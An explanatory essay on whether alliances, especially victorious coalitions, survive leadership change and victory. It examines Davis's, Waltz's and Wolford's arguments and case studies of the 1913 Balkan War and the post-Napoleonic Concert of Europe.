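A new leader who depends on different groups for support may change a country's foreign policy, even if its constitution stays the same. In *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009) tested whether such changes in leadership end alliances, using bilateral alliances between 1919 and 2001. They found that non-democracies were more likely to abandon an alliance before its scheduled end when a leader with a different base of support came to power, but that such changes had no effect in democracies.

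If a threat fades at about the same time as a new ruling group takes power, researchers can therefore mistakenly attribute the alliance's end to the fading threat when the new rulers would have ended it anyway. For example, when the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's alliance with the communist states of eastern Europe, dissolved in 1991, the Cold War was over and most of the members had replaced their communist governments since 1989.

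In *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, Leeds and Mattes (2022) examined leadership changes from 1918 to 2018. They again found that democracies kept to their alliances more consistently than non-democracies when leaders with different supporters took office. Democracies were also more consistent in economic sanctions and United Nations votes, but new leaders changed trade policy in both kinds of state. In *New Rice book*, Rice University's announcement of the study, Leeds said that Brexit and some of President Trump's changes to foreign policy may be exceptions to the historical pattern. Leeds and Mattes also consider whether political polarization and the weakening of democratic institutions could make democracies less consistent in future.

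## Do winning coalitions usually fall apart after victory?

Most alliances in these statistical studies never won a war together, so the studies provide little evidence about winning coalitions. The traditional view is that victors soon part. Lynch restates this view for American strategists in *Strategic Assessment 2025*, describing military alignments between great powers as normally temporary and based more on an immediate shared threat than on lasting common purpose.

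"Falling apart" can mean that the victors stop cooperating, look for allies against one another, or go to war. The theorists William Riker and Kenneth Waltz made more definite predictions.

### What Riker and Waltz expected

In 1962, Riker treated politics as a zero-sum game, in which one side can gain only what another loses. A coalition should therefore be just large enough to win, because every unnecessary member takes a share of the prize. After a total war eliminates the loser, the victors form a coalition of everyone, which Riker called worthless.

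Suppose four equally strong states have six provinces each. Three of them conquer the fourth and take two provinces each, so each now has eight. Their coalition is now larger than it needs to be. The three can gain nothing more as a group, but any two of them could attack the third and gain four provinces each.

The example works only because the number of provinces is fixed and fighting consumes no lives or resources. Real victors can also gain from trade and from spending less on their armies. Riker therefore had to assume that victors learn to think in zero-sum terms during the war and continue to do so for some time afterwards. This habit presumably fades, so his argument is most plausible for the first few years of peace.

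Waltz did not need this assumption. He argued that if states balance against power, the weaker victors should combine against the strongest as soon as the enemy has collapsed, if necessary with the state they have just defeated. In a passage that Davis quotes, he expected the break "in or just after the moment of victory".

### Davis's five coalitions

Davis tested these predictions on five victorious great-power coalitions between 1814 and 1945, including several of the theorists' favourite examples. He asked whether the allies fell out and, if so, whether over spoils or relative power. He counted a dispute as being over power if the allies began to balance against each other or could not divide the spoils because each feared that another would gain more.

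Ordinary disagreements did not count. Davis compares wartime allies to neighbours on the Mississippi who help one another during a flood and return to their usual habits when the water goes down. War produces unusually close cooperation, so some loosening afterwards is not a sign of hostility.

He found that the victors over Napoleon stayed together and that only the Second World War coalition fitted the theory. Even it fitted imperfectly, because Britain sided with the United States, its stronger partner, and the Americans accepted large Soviet territorial gains before breaking with Moscow over communist rule in eastern Europe. His readings of the other three coalitions are easier to dispute.

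### The Crimean coalition

In 1854 Britain and France went to war with Russia over its demands on the Ottoman Empire. Austria joined their alliance that December in return for a guarantee of its Italian possessions, but it did not fight. After Russia's defeat, the three powers signed a treaty in April 1856 to defend the peace settlement together. Davis concludes from this treaty that the three did not fall out.

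Davis accepts that the allies quarrelled. Britain and France pressed Austria to withdraw its troops from the Danubian Principalities, in what is now Romania. He doubts that they did so out of fear of Austrian power, because the occupation burdened an already overstretched empire. Lord Palmerston, the British prime minister, did worry about French power and about a French understanding with Russia. But he tried to control France by keeping it as an ally rather than looking for partners against it.

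Realists, who explain international politics mainly by power and security, can point to the war of 1859, when France and Sardinia, which had also fought Russia, went to war with Austria over northern Italy. The French emperor, Napoleon III, had first obtained a promise of neutrality from Russia. France had thus sought a defeated enemy's help against a former ally, which is close to what Waltz would expect. Davis is right about Britain and France, but he mentions the war of 1859 only in an endnote. The coalition did not really hold together, since two of its members fought a third within about three years.

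### Austria and Prussia after 1864

Austria and Prussia took the duchies of Schleswig and Holstein from Denmark in 1864 and were at war with each other by the summer of 1866. Davis thinks their quarrel over the duchies reflected a larger dispute about whether Germany would unite with Austria or without it. He doesn't think they fell out over the spoils, because they had already agreed in August 1865 that Prussia would have Schleswig and Austria would have Holstein.

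The realist reading is more convincing here. Whichever state led a united Germany would be much stronger than the other, so the larger dispute was also about relative power. Davis himself observes that the division favoured Prussia, because Schleswig helped it to control northern Germany while distant Holstein was of little use to Austria. He adds that both governments saw the agreement as a way to buy time. The agreement is therefore weak evidence that they had settled how to divide the spoils. Prussia won the war of 1866, annexed both duchies and pushed Austria out of German affairs.

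Yet the case is also a poor example of allies parting because a common threat has gone, since Denmark was too weak to threaten Austria or Prussia. The two were already rivals, and victory gave them a new dispute. They had nearly fought over the leadership of Germany in 1850, and Davis argues that Austria joined the Danish campaign partly to protect its position against Prussia.

### Britain and France after 1918

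Walt counts Britain and France among the victors who fell out, but Davis disputes this. He argues that both governments still saw Germany as the main danger to Europe and disagreed only about how to contain it.

The quarrel was over reparations, which the Allies set at 132 billion gold marks. France wanted the money to rebuild and also wanted to keep Germany weak. But Germany could pay only if its economy recovered, and a recovered Germany would be more dangerous. Britain thought economic recovery would make Europe more stable, so it urged France to be lenient. When France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr, Germany's industrial centre, in January 1923 to force payment, Britain stood aside. Davis reasons that Britain would have reacted strongly if it had seriously feared French domination. The dispute led to a negotiated payment plan in 1924, and in 1925 to the Locarno treaties, in which Germany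 guaranteed its border with France.

A realist could reply that Britain had no need to confront France, because a German recovery would limit French power anyway. Some people in Britain did fear French domination. A realist could also say that Britain and France stayed together because Germany, though beaten, was largely intact and still a common threat. Each reply is reasonable, but a realist who uses both is explaining both why Britain balanced against France and why it did not.

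Walt and Davis disagree partly about what counts as an alliance. Davis does not distinguish alliances from looser alignments. By the strict definition, Britain and France were not allies for most of the 1920s. Britain promised in 1919 to defend France, but only if the United States made a matching promise, which the Senate never approved. The wartime alliance lapsed, but much of the cooperation continued.

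Concern about relative power is easier to find in British and French dealings with the United States. The political scientist Scott Wolford argues in *The First World War ended with a whimper, not a bang* (The Monkey Cage, 2018) that Britain and France granted an armistice before conquering Germany partly because they were wary of their American partner. An advance on Berlin would have made them more dependent on American money and troops, which would have given President Woodrow Wilson more influence over the peace. Wilson was unsympathetic to their empires and to their plans for reparations and conquests.

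If Wolford is right, rivalry among the victors helped decide when the war ended. There were other reasons to stop, since the armies were exhausted and Germany had accepted terms that left it unable to resume the war. Afterwards, neither Britain nor France sought allies against the United States, although it was the strongest of the victors and Waltz's argument implies that they should have.

### Power or principles?

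Davis thinks victors part mainly because they disagree about the principles of the postwar order. A great war can discredit the old rules of international politics along with the state that lost. The winners must then agree on which governments and borders are legitimate, and if they cannot, their cooperation breaks down even when there is enough territory to satisfy them all. Davis concedes that successful divisions of spoils may appear rare, but points out that governments have sometimes agreed on one. Russia, Prussia and Austria partitioned Poland three times between 1772 and 1795, and in February 1917 France and Russia agreed to support each other's gains at Germany's expense.

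The Crimean coalition does not fit this explanation well. Davis writes that after the war Britain wanted to promote liberalism, France wanted to promote nationalism, and Austria wanted to return to conservative solidarity. Under this explanation, allies so divided should have fallen out, yet he counts them as staying together and elsewhere describes their values as converging. He could resolve this by counting the war of 1859 as a falling-out, since Napoleon III's support for Italian nationalism helped cause it. But then three of his five coalitions would have fallen out, and he could no longer call the outcome rare.

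Principles are also hard to separate from power. Napoleon III could present a Europe organised by nationality as a matter of principle, but it threatened the survival of the Austrian Empire, which ruled over Italians, Hungarians, Romanians and many others.

Principles, unlike power, may still explain whom a victor turns against. Napoleon III fought Austria, which stood in the way of his plans for Italy, but stayed on good terms with Britain, which was stronger.

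### How soon is "after victory"?

Davis concludes that victors rarely fall out and that their alliances decay over years or decades. He expects realists to answer that he has only found a delay, and he rejects this answer unless they can explain it. That is fair to Waltz, who expected a quick break. But Davis sets no time limit, and the result depends heavily on the limit chosen. The table compares his findings with the first war between great powers from the winning side.

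| Coalition and year of victory | Did it fall out, according to Davis? | First war between great-power members | Years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against Napoleon, 1815 | No | Britain and Russia, 1854 | 39 |
| Crimean War, 1856 | No | France and Austria, 1859 | 3 |
| Danish War, 1864 | Yes, over German unity | Austria and Prussia, 1866 | 2 |
| First World War, 1918 | No | Italy against Britain and France, 1940 | 22 |
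| Second World War, 1945 | Yes, partly over power | United States and China, 1950 | 5 |

None of the five coalitions ended in war between its members within a year of victory. Three did within six years, and all five eventually did.

A war between former allies years later may have nothing to do with their shared victory. Britain and Russia did not fight in 1854 over what they had taken from Napoleon, and China had a revolution between 1945 and 1950. Italy is harder to explain this way, because many Italians believed that their allies had cheated them of territory promised in 1915, and Mussolini used that grievance. An account that concentrates on Britain and France can easily miss this quarrel over spoils within the winning coalition.

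Five coalitions of great powers are also too few to show how often victors fall out. Davis acknowledges that a larger sample should include smaller states. His sample leaves out the Balkan League, whose members fought each other within weeks of making peace with the Ottomans. It also leaves out China and Vietnam, which were on Walt's list and went to war in 1979, six years after American troops left Vietnam. Davis has good evidence that victors don't always part quickly, but not enough to support his stronger conclusion that they seldom part.

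### Twelve coalitions out of twenty-six

Wolford's *The Problem of Shared Victory* (2017) examines how war-winning coalitions affect the peace that follows. In *Collective Deterrence in the Shadow of Shifting Power*, Phillips and Wolford (2021) counted 26 such coalitions since 1815 and found that in 12 of them, or 46 percent, at least two members later went to war with each other. War between former partners is therefore far from rare, but it is not the usual result.

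To explain the difference, Phillips and Wolford built a model in which the victors' relative power changes after the war. A victor that is growing stronger faces the commitment problem from Fearon's model, because its partners doubt that it will respect the settlement. A defeated enemy that remains strong can solve this problem. If the victors fight each other, the enemy may overturn the settlement and all of them may lose what they won, so each has a reason to keep its promises.

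In a simplified version of Fearon's example, state A is rising and will later be able to take four fifths of the prize. State B expects this and prefers to fight at once, which is worth 4 to B. If B could rely on A to leave it half the prize in every period, peace would be worth 5 and B would not fight. Now suppose that A and B won the prize from a third state, and that if A demands more than half, their cooperation ends and the third state may take everything back. If the chance of that is 20 percent, A can expect 80 percent of four fifths, or 0.64 of the prize, which is more than the half it would get by keeping its word. At 50 percent, A can expect only 0.4 and does better to keep its word. A's promise to take only half becomes believable once the chance exceeds 37.5 percent.

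The historical data showed the same pattern. Shifts in power within a coalition were associated with a higher probability of war between its members, but only when the defeated side was not too powerful. This supports a narrower version of the traditional claim, that losing a common enemy is dangerous when the victors' relative power is also changing and much less so when it is stable. The finding also gives realists the explanation for delay that Davis asked for, because power may shift long after a victory. Britain and France in the 1920s fit the argument reasonably well, since both expected Germany to recover.

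The figure of 12 in 26 does not show how soon the wars came, and it leaves out alliances that lapsed without a war. It also depends on the size of the coalitions, because a war between any two members is enough for a coalition to be counted. If each pair of members had an independent 5 percent chance of fighting, a coalition of two would have a 5 percent chance of being counted, while a coalition of ten, which has 45 pairs, would have a chance of about 90 percent.

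The figure also does not show that winning a war together makes states more likely to fight each other. Victorious allies are often neighbours or great powers, and such states fight each other more than most whether or not they have been allies. Testing whether victory itself adds to the danger would require comparing victorious allies with similar pairs of states that had not won a war together.

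## Why did the Balkan allies fight each other in 1913?

The Balkan League broke up faster than any of the five coalitions Davis studied. Its members, Bulgaria, Serbia, Greece and Montenegro, went to war with the Ottoman Empire in October 1912 and signed a peace treaty on 30 May 1913. On the night of 29–30 June, Bulgarian troops attacked the Serbs and the Greeks. The allies had expected to quarrel over the conquered land, and two of them had signed a detailed treaty to settle the matter in advance.

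### One treaty with a map and one without

All four states wanted Ottoman territory whose inhabitants they regarded as their own people. Their claims overlapped most in Macedonia, the region around Skopje, Bitola and Salonica, and for years this had kept them from forming an alliance. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Report of the International Commission to Inquire into the Causes and Conduct* (1914), which covers the two Balkan wars, lists the failed attempts. In 1904, for example, Serbia and Bulgaria gave up on an offensive alliance after arguing about frontiers for three days. They changed their minds after the Young Turks, who had seized power in Constantinople in 1908, put more pressure on the empire's Christians, and after Italy attacked the empire in September 1911.

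Serbia and Bulgaria signed their alliance on 13 March 1912. Pollitecon's text of the *Treaty of Friendship and Alliance* (1912) includes a secret annex about any land they might take together. They would hold it in common at first and divide it within three months of the peace. Serbia would get the land north and west of the Shar Mountains, and Bulgaria the land east of the Rhodope Mountains and the Struma River. The territory in between, which was most of Macedonia, would become a self-governing province. If the allies found self-government impossible, Serbia would claim nothing beyond a line from the old Bulgarian border to Lake Ohrid. The Tsar of Russia would decide how much of the disputed zone, between that line and the Shar Mountains, Serbia could keep. Either ally could refer any other disagreement about the treaty to Russia for a final decision.

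Nekljudov (1920), Russia's minister in Sofia, recalls in *Diplomatic Reminiscences before and during the World War, 1911-1917* that the two sides spent four months on this frontier and fought bitterly over every village and stream.

Bulgaria's treaty with Greece, signed on 29 May 1912, did not say how the two countries would divide territory. The Greek prime minister, Eleftherios Venizelos, had wanted it to. But both countries wanted Salonica and time was short, so they left the subject out, according to Project Rastko's *The Formation of the Balkan Alliance of 1912*, an extract from an American diplomatic handbook of 1918. The Carnegie commission believed that Bulgaria secretly planned to reach Salonica first.

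### How the war upset the division

The allies won most of their victories within weeks. The Bulgarians fought the main Ottoman army in Thrace, the region west of Constantinople (Hall 2014, *Balkan Wars 1912-1913*). Meanwhile the Serbs overran most of Macedonia and marched through Albania to the Adriatic, and the Greeks entered Salonica on 8 November.

Serbia and Bulgaria had each promised to send at least 100,000 men to Macedonia. Shortly before the war, their general staffs agreed that Bulgaria could send almost its whole army to Thrace instead. This made military sense, but it meant other armies would occupy Macedonia, the land Bulgaria wanted most.

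| Territory | Serbian-Bulgarian treaty | Who held it in spring 1913 |
|---|---|---|
| North and west of the Shar Mountains | Serbia | Mostly Serbia, but the great powers reserved Albania for a new state |
| Disputed zone, including Skopje | The Tsar would decide | Serbia |
| Macedonia beyond the line, including Bitola | Serbia would make no claim | Mostly Serbia and Greece |
| East of the Struma and the Rhodopes | Bulgaria | Mostly Bulgaria |

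Albanian independence worsened the dispute between the allies. Albanian leaders declared it in November 1912 with Austrian and Italian support, and Austria refused to let Serbia have an Adriatic port. Serbia had expected one as part of its share of the spoils, and the annex had no provision for outside powers withholding part of that share. Hall explains that Serbia then tried to keep Macedonia as compensation.

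In May 1913 the Serbian prime minister, Nikola Pašić, formally asked Bulgaria to revise the treaty. He argued that Serbia had lost the Adriatic coast while Bulgaria had gained Thrace. He added that Bulgaria had not sent the promised troops to Macedonia, although Serbia had helped Bulgaria besiege Adrianople. The complaint about troops was weak because the Serbian general staff had agreed to the change, though the Serbs later said they had done so under pressure.

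The loss of Albania cannot be the whole explanation. The Carnegie commission reports that Serbia claimed Prilep and Ohrid, both beyond the agreed line, in a secret circular of September 1912, before the war started. As its army advanced, the Serbian government also claimed Bitola and then a common border with Greece. The commission leaned towards Bulgaria, since it regarded most of the Slavs in Macedonia as Bulgarians and accepted the Bulgarian reading of the treaty. But if its date for the circular is right, losing Albania gave Serbia a better argument for a claim it was already making.

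Serbia and Greece now both wanted to keep what they held. On 5 May 1913, 25 days before the peace with the Ottomans, they signed the agreement reproduced in Pollitecon's *Secret Protocol Between Greece And Serbia* (1913). They agreed to fix their borders by "effective possession", with each in principle keeping what its army had occupied, and to support each other's claims against Bulgaria. If Bulgaria refused mediation or arbitration and turned to force or threats, they would fight it together. Greece also guaranteed Serbian trade through Salonica for fifty years, which partly made up for the lost Adriatic port. Montenegro later endorsed the pact that followed, according to *1913 Treaty of London Brings the First Balkan War to an End*, from the Bulgarian news agency BTA.

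In Pollitecon's text of the *Treaty of London* (1913), the Ottoman sultan cedes nearly all his European territory except Albania to "the Allied Sovereigns" jointly. The treaty does not specify how the victors would divide it.

### An arbiter who could not enforce a ruling

That left the Tsar to mediate. Hall calls Russia's mediation feeble, and the encyclopedia 1914-1918-Online adds that Russia had been displeased to see Bulgarian troops come close to taking Constantinople. The Carnegie commission describes a more active effort. On 8 June the Tsar reminded the kings of Serbia and Bulgaria that they had to submit to his decision, and Russia's minister in Belgrade persuaded Serbia to accept arbitration on 21 June. But Russia's main threat was to abandon whichever state disobeyed, which would have left Serbia exposed to Austria, or Bulgaria to Romania and the Ottomans. The threat was serious,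 but carrying it out would have lost Russia a client in the Balkans.

Bulgaria and Serbia had also accepted arbitration with different ideas of what the Tsar would decide. Bulgaria wanted him to rule only on the disputed zone. Pašić told his parliament that he had agreed because he was convinced the Tsar would look beyond it, and another deputy said that Serbia could accept no ruling that ignored its need for the Vardar valley, which runs through the middle of Macedonia. Bulgaria also had reason to distrust the Tsar, since Russian diplomats had already advised it to give up some towns that the treaty barred Serbia from claiming.

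### Why Bulgaria attacked

After the peace, Bulgaria moved its armies from Thrace to Macedonia. Its soldiers had been in the field since the autumn and wanted to go home for the harvest. On 21 June their commander, General Mihail Savov, telegraphed that Bulgaria had to either go to war or demobilize within ten days. He wrote that if the army went home, the Serbs and Greeks would keep the land. The next day the new prime minister, Stoyan Danev, told his cabinet that Serbia would probably fight even after a ruling. He argued that Bulgaria should therefore fight now, because it would struggle to reassemble the army in the autumn.

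This is the reasoning in Fearon's model, in which a state attacks because it expects to be weaker later. The shift need not be large. With the values in the earlier example, a rise in the opponents' chance of winning from 50 to about 57 percent makes immediate war the better choice. Danev's case was weaker than the model's, because Serbia and Greece also had tired soldiers and harvests to bring in. If all three armies had gone home, the balance of strength might have changed little, but Serbia and Greece would still have held the land.

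Nearly all of Danev's colleagues argued for peace, and that same day he agreed to go to St Petersburg, provided the Tsar ruled within eight days. He never went. On 28 June Savov ordered an attack for the following evening. According to his telegrams, he hoped to frighten Russia into a quick decision, force concessions from Serbia and Greece, and seize ground before the European powers stepped in to stop the fighting.

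Nobody has fully established who made the decision. Savov said he had followed an order, and King Ferdinand was rumoured to be responsible. The previous prime minister, Ivan Geshov, also blamed Ferdinand, according to *The reconstruction of South-Eastern Europe*, a pro-Serbian book from the First World War. In *Bulgaria attacks her allies*, a later chapter of his memoir, Russia's minister recalls telephoning Danev for an explanation. Danev told him he had heard only of some incident, and later that day called it a "misunderstanding". On 1 July the cabinet made Savov halt the offensive and then removed him.

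By then Serbia and Greece had no reason to stop. Romania invaded Bulgaria on 11 July, and the Ottomans retook Adrianople on 22 July. Bulgaria lost most of Macedonia to Serbia and Greece, and southern Dobruja to Romania, in the Treaty of Bucharest of 10 August. By Hall's figures, Bulgaria lost about 65,000 men in the two wars, probably more than its three former allies combined.

### Spoils, power, opinion or error?

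The allies fought over the spoils. Ke, Konrad and Morath (2015) found in an experiment that unequal sharing makes victorious allies more likely to fight each other. But in 1913 the allies did not agree on what an equal share would be. Serbia compared its gains with Bulgaria's, while Bulgaria compared its gains with what the treaty had promised.

The balance of power also mattered. In its military convention with Greece, Bulgaria had promised an army of 300,000, against 120,000 from Greece, and Serbia had promised Bulgaria at least 150,000. Serbia and Greece therefore did what Waltz would expect of the weaker victors and combined against the strongest, even before the peace. Their protocol also mentions "equilibrium between the three States". That could have been a respectable excuse for keeping land, but the two motives are hard to separate because the disputed land would also have made Bulgaria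 stronger.

More importantly, the war had changed which ally needed to use force. Because Bulgarian troops had not occupied their side of the line, Bulgaria had to attack, or rely on the Tsar, to get what the treaty had promised it. If they had occupied it, Serbia would have had to attack to get more than the treaty allowed.

Public opinion and the armies left the politicians little room to compromise. The treaty was secret, so the Bulgarian public had never accepted giving up any of Macedonia, and many people rejected the idea of a disputed zone once they heard of it. In Serbia, the heir to the throne led a military party that pushed Pašić into demanding more. Pašić and Geshov arranged to meet on the frontier on 2 June, but Pašić first had to read out his case for revision in parliament, which made it hard for him to back down. Geshov had already resigned by the time they met. Macedonian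 activists later threatened to kill Danev if he left for St Petersburg. The Carnegie commission thought that Bulgaria should have made any concessions by February, when the two governments could still negotiate quietly. That is plausible, although the Serbian army was already demanding more than Pašić was.

Miscalculation in Sofia explains when the war began and why it went so badly for Bulgaria. A few days before the attack, the Bulgarian legation in St Petersburg had warned that Romania would certainly invade and that no great power would help. But miscalculation does not explain why the allies quarrelled. According to the pro-Serbian book, war was inevitable even without Bulgaria's attack. The book is partisan, though Danev expected much the same. That claim goes too far, because Bulgaria could have sent its army home and accepted the loss of most of Macedonia, which it lost anyway.

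### What the case says about other alliances

Agreeing on a division beforehand did not keep the peace. Bulgaria had a detailed partition treaty with Serbia and none with Greece, and it fought both. Serbia and Greece had not agreed on a border before the war, yet they settled one peacefully because their armies already held most of what they wanted and both had Bulgaria as a rival. This comparison is only suggestive, because the three relationships affected one another. Bulgaria might have fought only one of its neighbours if the two had not joined forces.

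The Balkan allies formed their League even though they expected to quarrel over Macedonia. Dymarski (2014) argues that Bulgaria, Serbia and Greece each intended to take as much of it as possible, whatever the treaties said. The prospect of a quarrel had blocked earlier alliances, and the League formed only when the Ottomans looked weak enough to beat and threatening enough to make waiting dangerous. Some Bulgarian ministers also trusted the arbitration clause to keep a quarrel from becoming a war, and they might have refused to sign had they known how weak it was.

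One case cannot show how often victorious allies fight each other, or whether an arbiter with an army would have prevented this war. The victors over Napoleon also quarrelled over conquered land in 1815 but did not fight each other. The League is an especially poor guide to defensive alliances because its members joined largely to take territory from a declining empire.

The case also does not fit well with the model in *Collective Deterrence in the Shadow of Shifting Power*, in which victors keep their promises if a defeated enemy is strong enough to profit from their falling out. Russia had warned Bulgaria that the Ottomans would join in, and they were strong enough to retake Adrianople within four weeks of Bulgaria's attack. One exception does not overturn the wider pattern, and Savov may not have expected the Ottomans to have time to act, because he was counting on the European powers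 to stop the war early.

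## How did the victors over Napoleon avoid war with each other?

The states that defeated Napoleon nearly fought each other over the land they had won together, as the Balkan allies actually did a century later. At the end of 1814 they were preparing for war, and Britain and Austria allied with defeated France against Russia and Prussia. The four settled the dispute within weeks, and no two of them went to war with each other until 1854.

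### Poland, Saxony and a secret treaty

Russian troops held the Duchy of Warsaw, which Napoleon had created from Polish land that Prussia and Austria had taken in the eighteenth-century partitions. Tsar Alexander I wanted to turn most of it into a kingdom of Poland with himself as king. Prussia would then lose most of its Polish land, even though Russia had secretly promised in 1813 to restore Prussia to its position of 1805. Prussia therefore claimed all of Saxony, whose king had been slow to desert Napoleon. Austria objected because Russia would then hold Cracow and Prussia would hold Dresden, both close to Austria's borders.

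Viscount Castlereagh, the British foreign secretary, first tried to unite Austria and Prussia against Russia. Webster's *The Congress of Vienna, 1814-1815* describes the bargain Castlereagh arranged in October 1814. Austria would let Prussia have Saxony if Prussia helped to oppose Tsar Alexander in Poland, and Britain, Austria and Prussia would all threaten not to recognise the Tsar's gains. The plan collapsed when Alexander berated the Austrian and Prussian ministers in front of their monarchs and the King of Prussia gave way. Austria withdrew its offer, so Prussia now needed Russian help to get Saxony. Russia let Prussian troops take over the occupation there.

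Alexander was hard to bargain with because he already had what he wanted. He told the French representative, Talleyrand, that he had 200,000 men in the duchy, and added, "Let them drive me out if they can!" Slantchev (2005) quotes this remark in *Territory and Commitment* as evidence that Russia gained Poland by strength rather than by any agreed principle.

On 27 November 1814, the British cabinet told Castlereagh that Britain could not go to war over anything then under discussion at Vienna. About three weeks after receiving this instruction, on 3 January 1815, he signed a treaty that provided for war. It allied Britain and Austria with France, which they had beaten nine months before. According to King's Collections' *The Congress of Vienna*, Talleyrand proposed the treaty because he saw a chance to win France a seat among the great powers.

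The treaty was secret, so it could deter Prussia and Russia only as far as they suspected it existed. Losing Russian support probably mattered more to Prussia. Alexander had secured Poland and would not risk a war over Prussia's claim to Saxony, so he joined the others in pressing Prussia to accept less than half of what it had demanded there. France joined the inner committee of great powers on 9 January, and the five had settled most of the dispute by the end of February.

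| State | Main aim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Nearly all of the Duchy of Warsaw | Most of it, as a kingdom under the Tsar |
| Prussia | All of Saxony | About half of Saxony, Posen in Poland, and land on the Rhine |
| Austria | To limit Russian and Prussian gains | Galicia in Poland, and Lombardy and Venetia in Italy |
| Britain | Naval bases, and no dominant power in Europe | Captured colonies with naval bases, and a larger Netherlands as a barrier to France |
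| France | An end to its isolation | A place among the five powers, but no new land |

The victors at Vienna had land to spare, unlike the Balkan allies. Napoleon had abolished most of the small German states, and the settlement restored only 38 of more than 350. The powers could therefore compensate Prussia on the Rhine for what it had not received in Poland and Saxony. They also had a rough way to compare shares, whereas the Balkan allies never agreed on one. A committee that Castlereagh had proposed counted the inhabitants of each territory, though Talleyrand complained that this ignored the quality of the land and people.

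Population counts, however, were a poor guide to future power. By the standards of 1815, Prussia seemed to have done badly, because it had exchanged obedient Polish serfs for Rhineland Catholics who had lived under French rule for twenty years. Nobody foresaw that the Rhineland would become the basis of Prussian industry, and so of the strength with which Prussia defeated Austria in 1866.

### An alliance with France and against it

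Napoleon escaped from exile and landed in France on 1 March 1815. On 25 March the four allies renewed their alliance. According to the text printed in Hansard, each promised 150,000 men and agreed not to stop fighting without the others' consent. After Waterloo they imposed a second peace on France, which lost a little more territory and had to pay 700 million francs and support an army of occupation for up to five years.

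On the same day, 20 November, they signed the Quadruple Alliance, printed in the House of Commons' *Treaties of Peace and Alliance*. Each power would supply another 60,000 men if France attacked the occupying army or if they had to go to war again to uphold the settlement. They promised to keep Napoleon's family from power in France for ever, with all their forces if necessary. They promised only to agree on what to do if a new revolution broke out there. Article VI committed them to meet at fixed periods to discuss their common interests and the peace of Europe.

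These meetings began what historians call the Concert of Europe, in which the great powers consulted one another about European crises and limited what each tried to gain from them. France joined in 1818, when the powers met at Aix-la-Chapelle and agreed to withdraw the occupying army early. Davis describes this as turning the Quadruple Alliance into a Quintuple Alliance. But Slantchev adds that the original four also renewed their own alliance against France and told the French government so in confidence.

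### Which parts of the Concert lasted

The regular meetings under Article VI lasted only until 1822. After revolts in Spain and Naples in 1820, Russia, Austria and Prussia claimed a general right to intervene where revolution had overthrown a government. Castlereagh accepted that Austria could restore order in Naples, where it had a recognised interest, but rejected the general right. At Verona in 1822 the continental powers approved a French invasion of Spain despite British objections. Castlereagh's successor, George Canning, said that conferences were "useless if we are in agreement, dangerous if we are not".

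The powers kept settling individual crises together for much longer. When the Belgians revolted against the Dutch king in 1830, Prussia was tempted to help the Dutch, and France to take Belgian land. A French warning kept Prussia out, and the prospect of war with the other powers restrained France. A conference in London made Belgium independent and neutral. French armies twice marched in to drive out the Dutch and withdrew both times. The powers also promised in writing not to seek territory or exclusive influence in Belgium. Three of them had made the same promise about Greece when they intervened there in 1827.

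The four victors could still combine against France 25 years after Waterloo. In 1840 France backed the ruler of Egypt against the Ottoman sultan, and the four imposed a settlement without France. France mobilised nearly half a million men, but King Louis-Philippe backed down and forced out the minister responsible.

The longest-lasting achievement was peace between the great powers. Slantchev gives a count of 20 wars between them from 1715 to 1814, or about one every five years. At that rate, they would have fought about eight more over the next four decades, but they fought only one, the Crimean War.

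The Crimean War ended regular cooperation among the powers. The Vienna settlement had not covered the Ottoman Empire, so they had no agreed limits there when Russia pressed its demands in 1853. Britain and France defeated Russia, and the peace treaty barred it from keeping a fleet in the Black Sea. Russia, which had defended the European settlement, then began to work against it. In 1848 Russia, backed by Britain and France, had made Prussia break off an attack on Denmark, but it did not stop Prussia from attacking again in 1864, this time with Austria.

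The four powers had promised to exclude Napoleon's family from power in France, but none of them went to war to remove his nephew, who became emperor as Napoleon III in 1852. In 1854 Britain allied with him against Russia.

### Was it exhaustion, or fear of revolution?

Exhaustion after two decades of war surely made governments more cautious, but it does not by itself explain the peace. It should have been greatest in the winter of 1814–15, when they were preparing to fight each other. Slantchev also points out that governments did not give up war as an instrument of policy after the First World War or other long wars.

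Fear of revolution explains more of their restraint. Jervis argues in *From Balance to Concert* that rulers thought war and revolution caused each other. They therefore largely stopped stirring up revolts in rival countries and avoided humiliating other governments in ways that might bring them down. France's rulers could overturn the settlement only by a large war, and mobilising the country for one might have cost them the throne. But Britain feared revolution less than the three eastern monarchies did. Their fear kept them together but drove Britain out of the regular meetings.

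### Jervis's conditions for a concert

Fear of revolution is part of Jervis's larger argument that concerts form only after a great war against a state that tried to dominate the rest. Such a war makes another war seem too damaging. It also makes the defeated state look unusually dangerous, so the victors are less willing to ally with it against each other.

He compares their situation to a repeated Prisoners' Dilemma. In this game each side gains most by exploiting a partner that cooperates, but both do better by cooperating than by competing. Suppose exploitation ends cooperation for good. A state then does better to cooperate when

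*δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)*

In Fearon's model, a government gains *T* in one period by exploiting its partner, *R* from mutual cooperation and *P* from mutual competition, and *δ* is the weight it puts on the next period. If *T*, *R* and *P* are 5, 3 and 1, cooperation needs a *δ* of at least 0.5. Suppose a great war has just ended. Competition might bring back the old enemy, so *P* falls to −2, and the other victors would oppose any exploiter, so *T* falls to 4. Cooperation then needs a *δ* of only about 0.17, so even fairly impatient governments can sustain it. As memories of the war fade, *T* and *P* rise back toward their earlier values and cooperation becomes harder again.

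This is a good account of why victors might cooperate, but the evidence for it is thin. Jervis counts only two other concerts, in 1919–20 and 1945–46, and admits that one could doubt whether either really existed. Humphreys, in *Concerts as a Mode of Ordering in World Politics*, objects that Jervis bases his definition on the nineteenth-century Concert itself. Jervis's theory also fits the start of the period badly, since Britain and Austria were willing to ally with France in January 1815.

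### New rules or binding institutions?

The historian Paul Schroeder thinks the statesmen had changed. In his view, they had learned from the wars that the old competition for territory ruined everyone, and they came to accept new rules. The Security History Network (2019) summarises his central point as a widespread acceptance that the powers should manage Europe's crises collectively. The best evidence is that powers held back when nobody could have forced them to. When the Greeks revolted against the Ottomans in 1821, no coalition was ready to stop Russia from invading, but Tsar Alexander waited for the other powers' approval.

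Slantchev replies that Schroeder never explains why so many governments changed their preferences, or why they went back to war so readily after 1853. Alexander's conduct over Poland is also hard to reconcile with the idea that rulers followed new rules. These are strong objections, but Slantchev's own explanation of the Greek case, that Russia held back because it did not want to wreck a European system it valued, is close to Schroeder's. Rulers who value a system for long enough may come to treat its rules as binding, and their behaviour would look much the same whichever motive they acted on.

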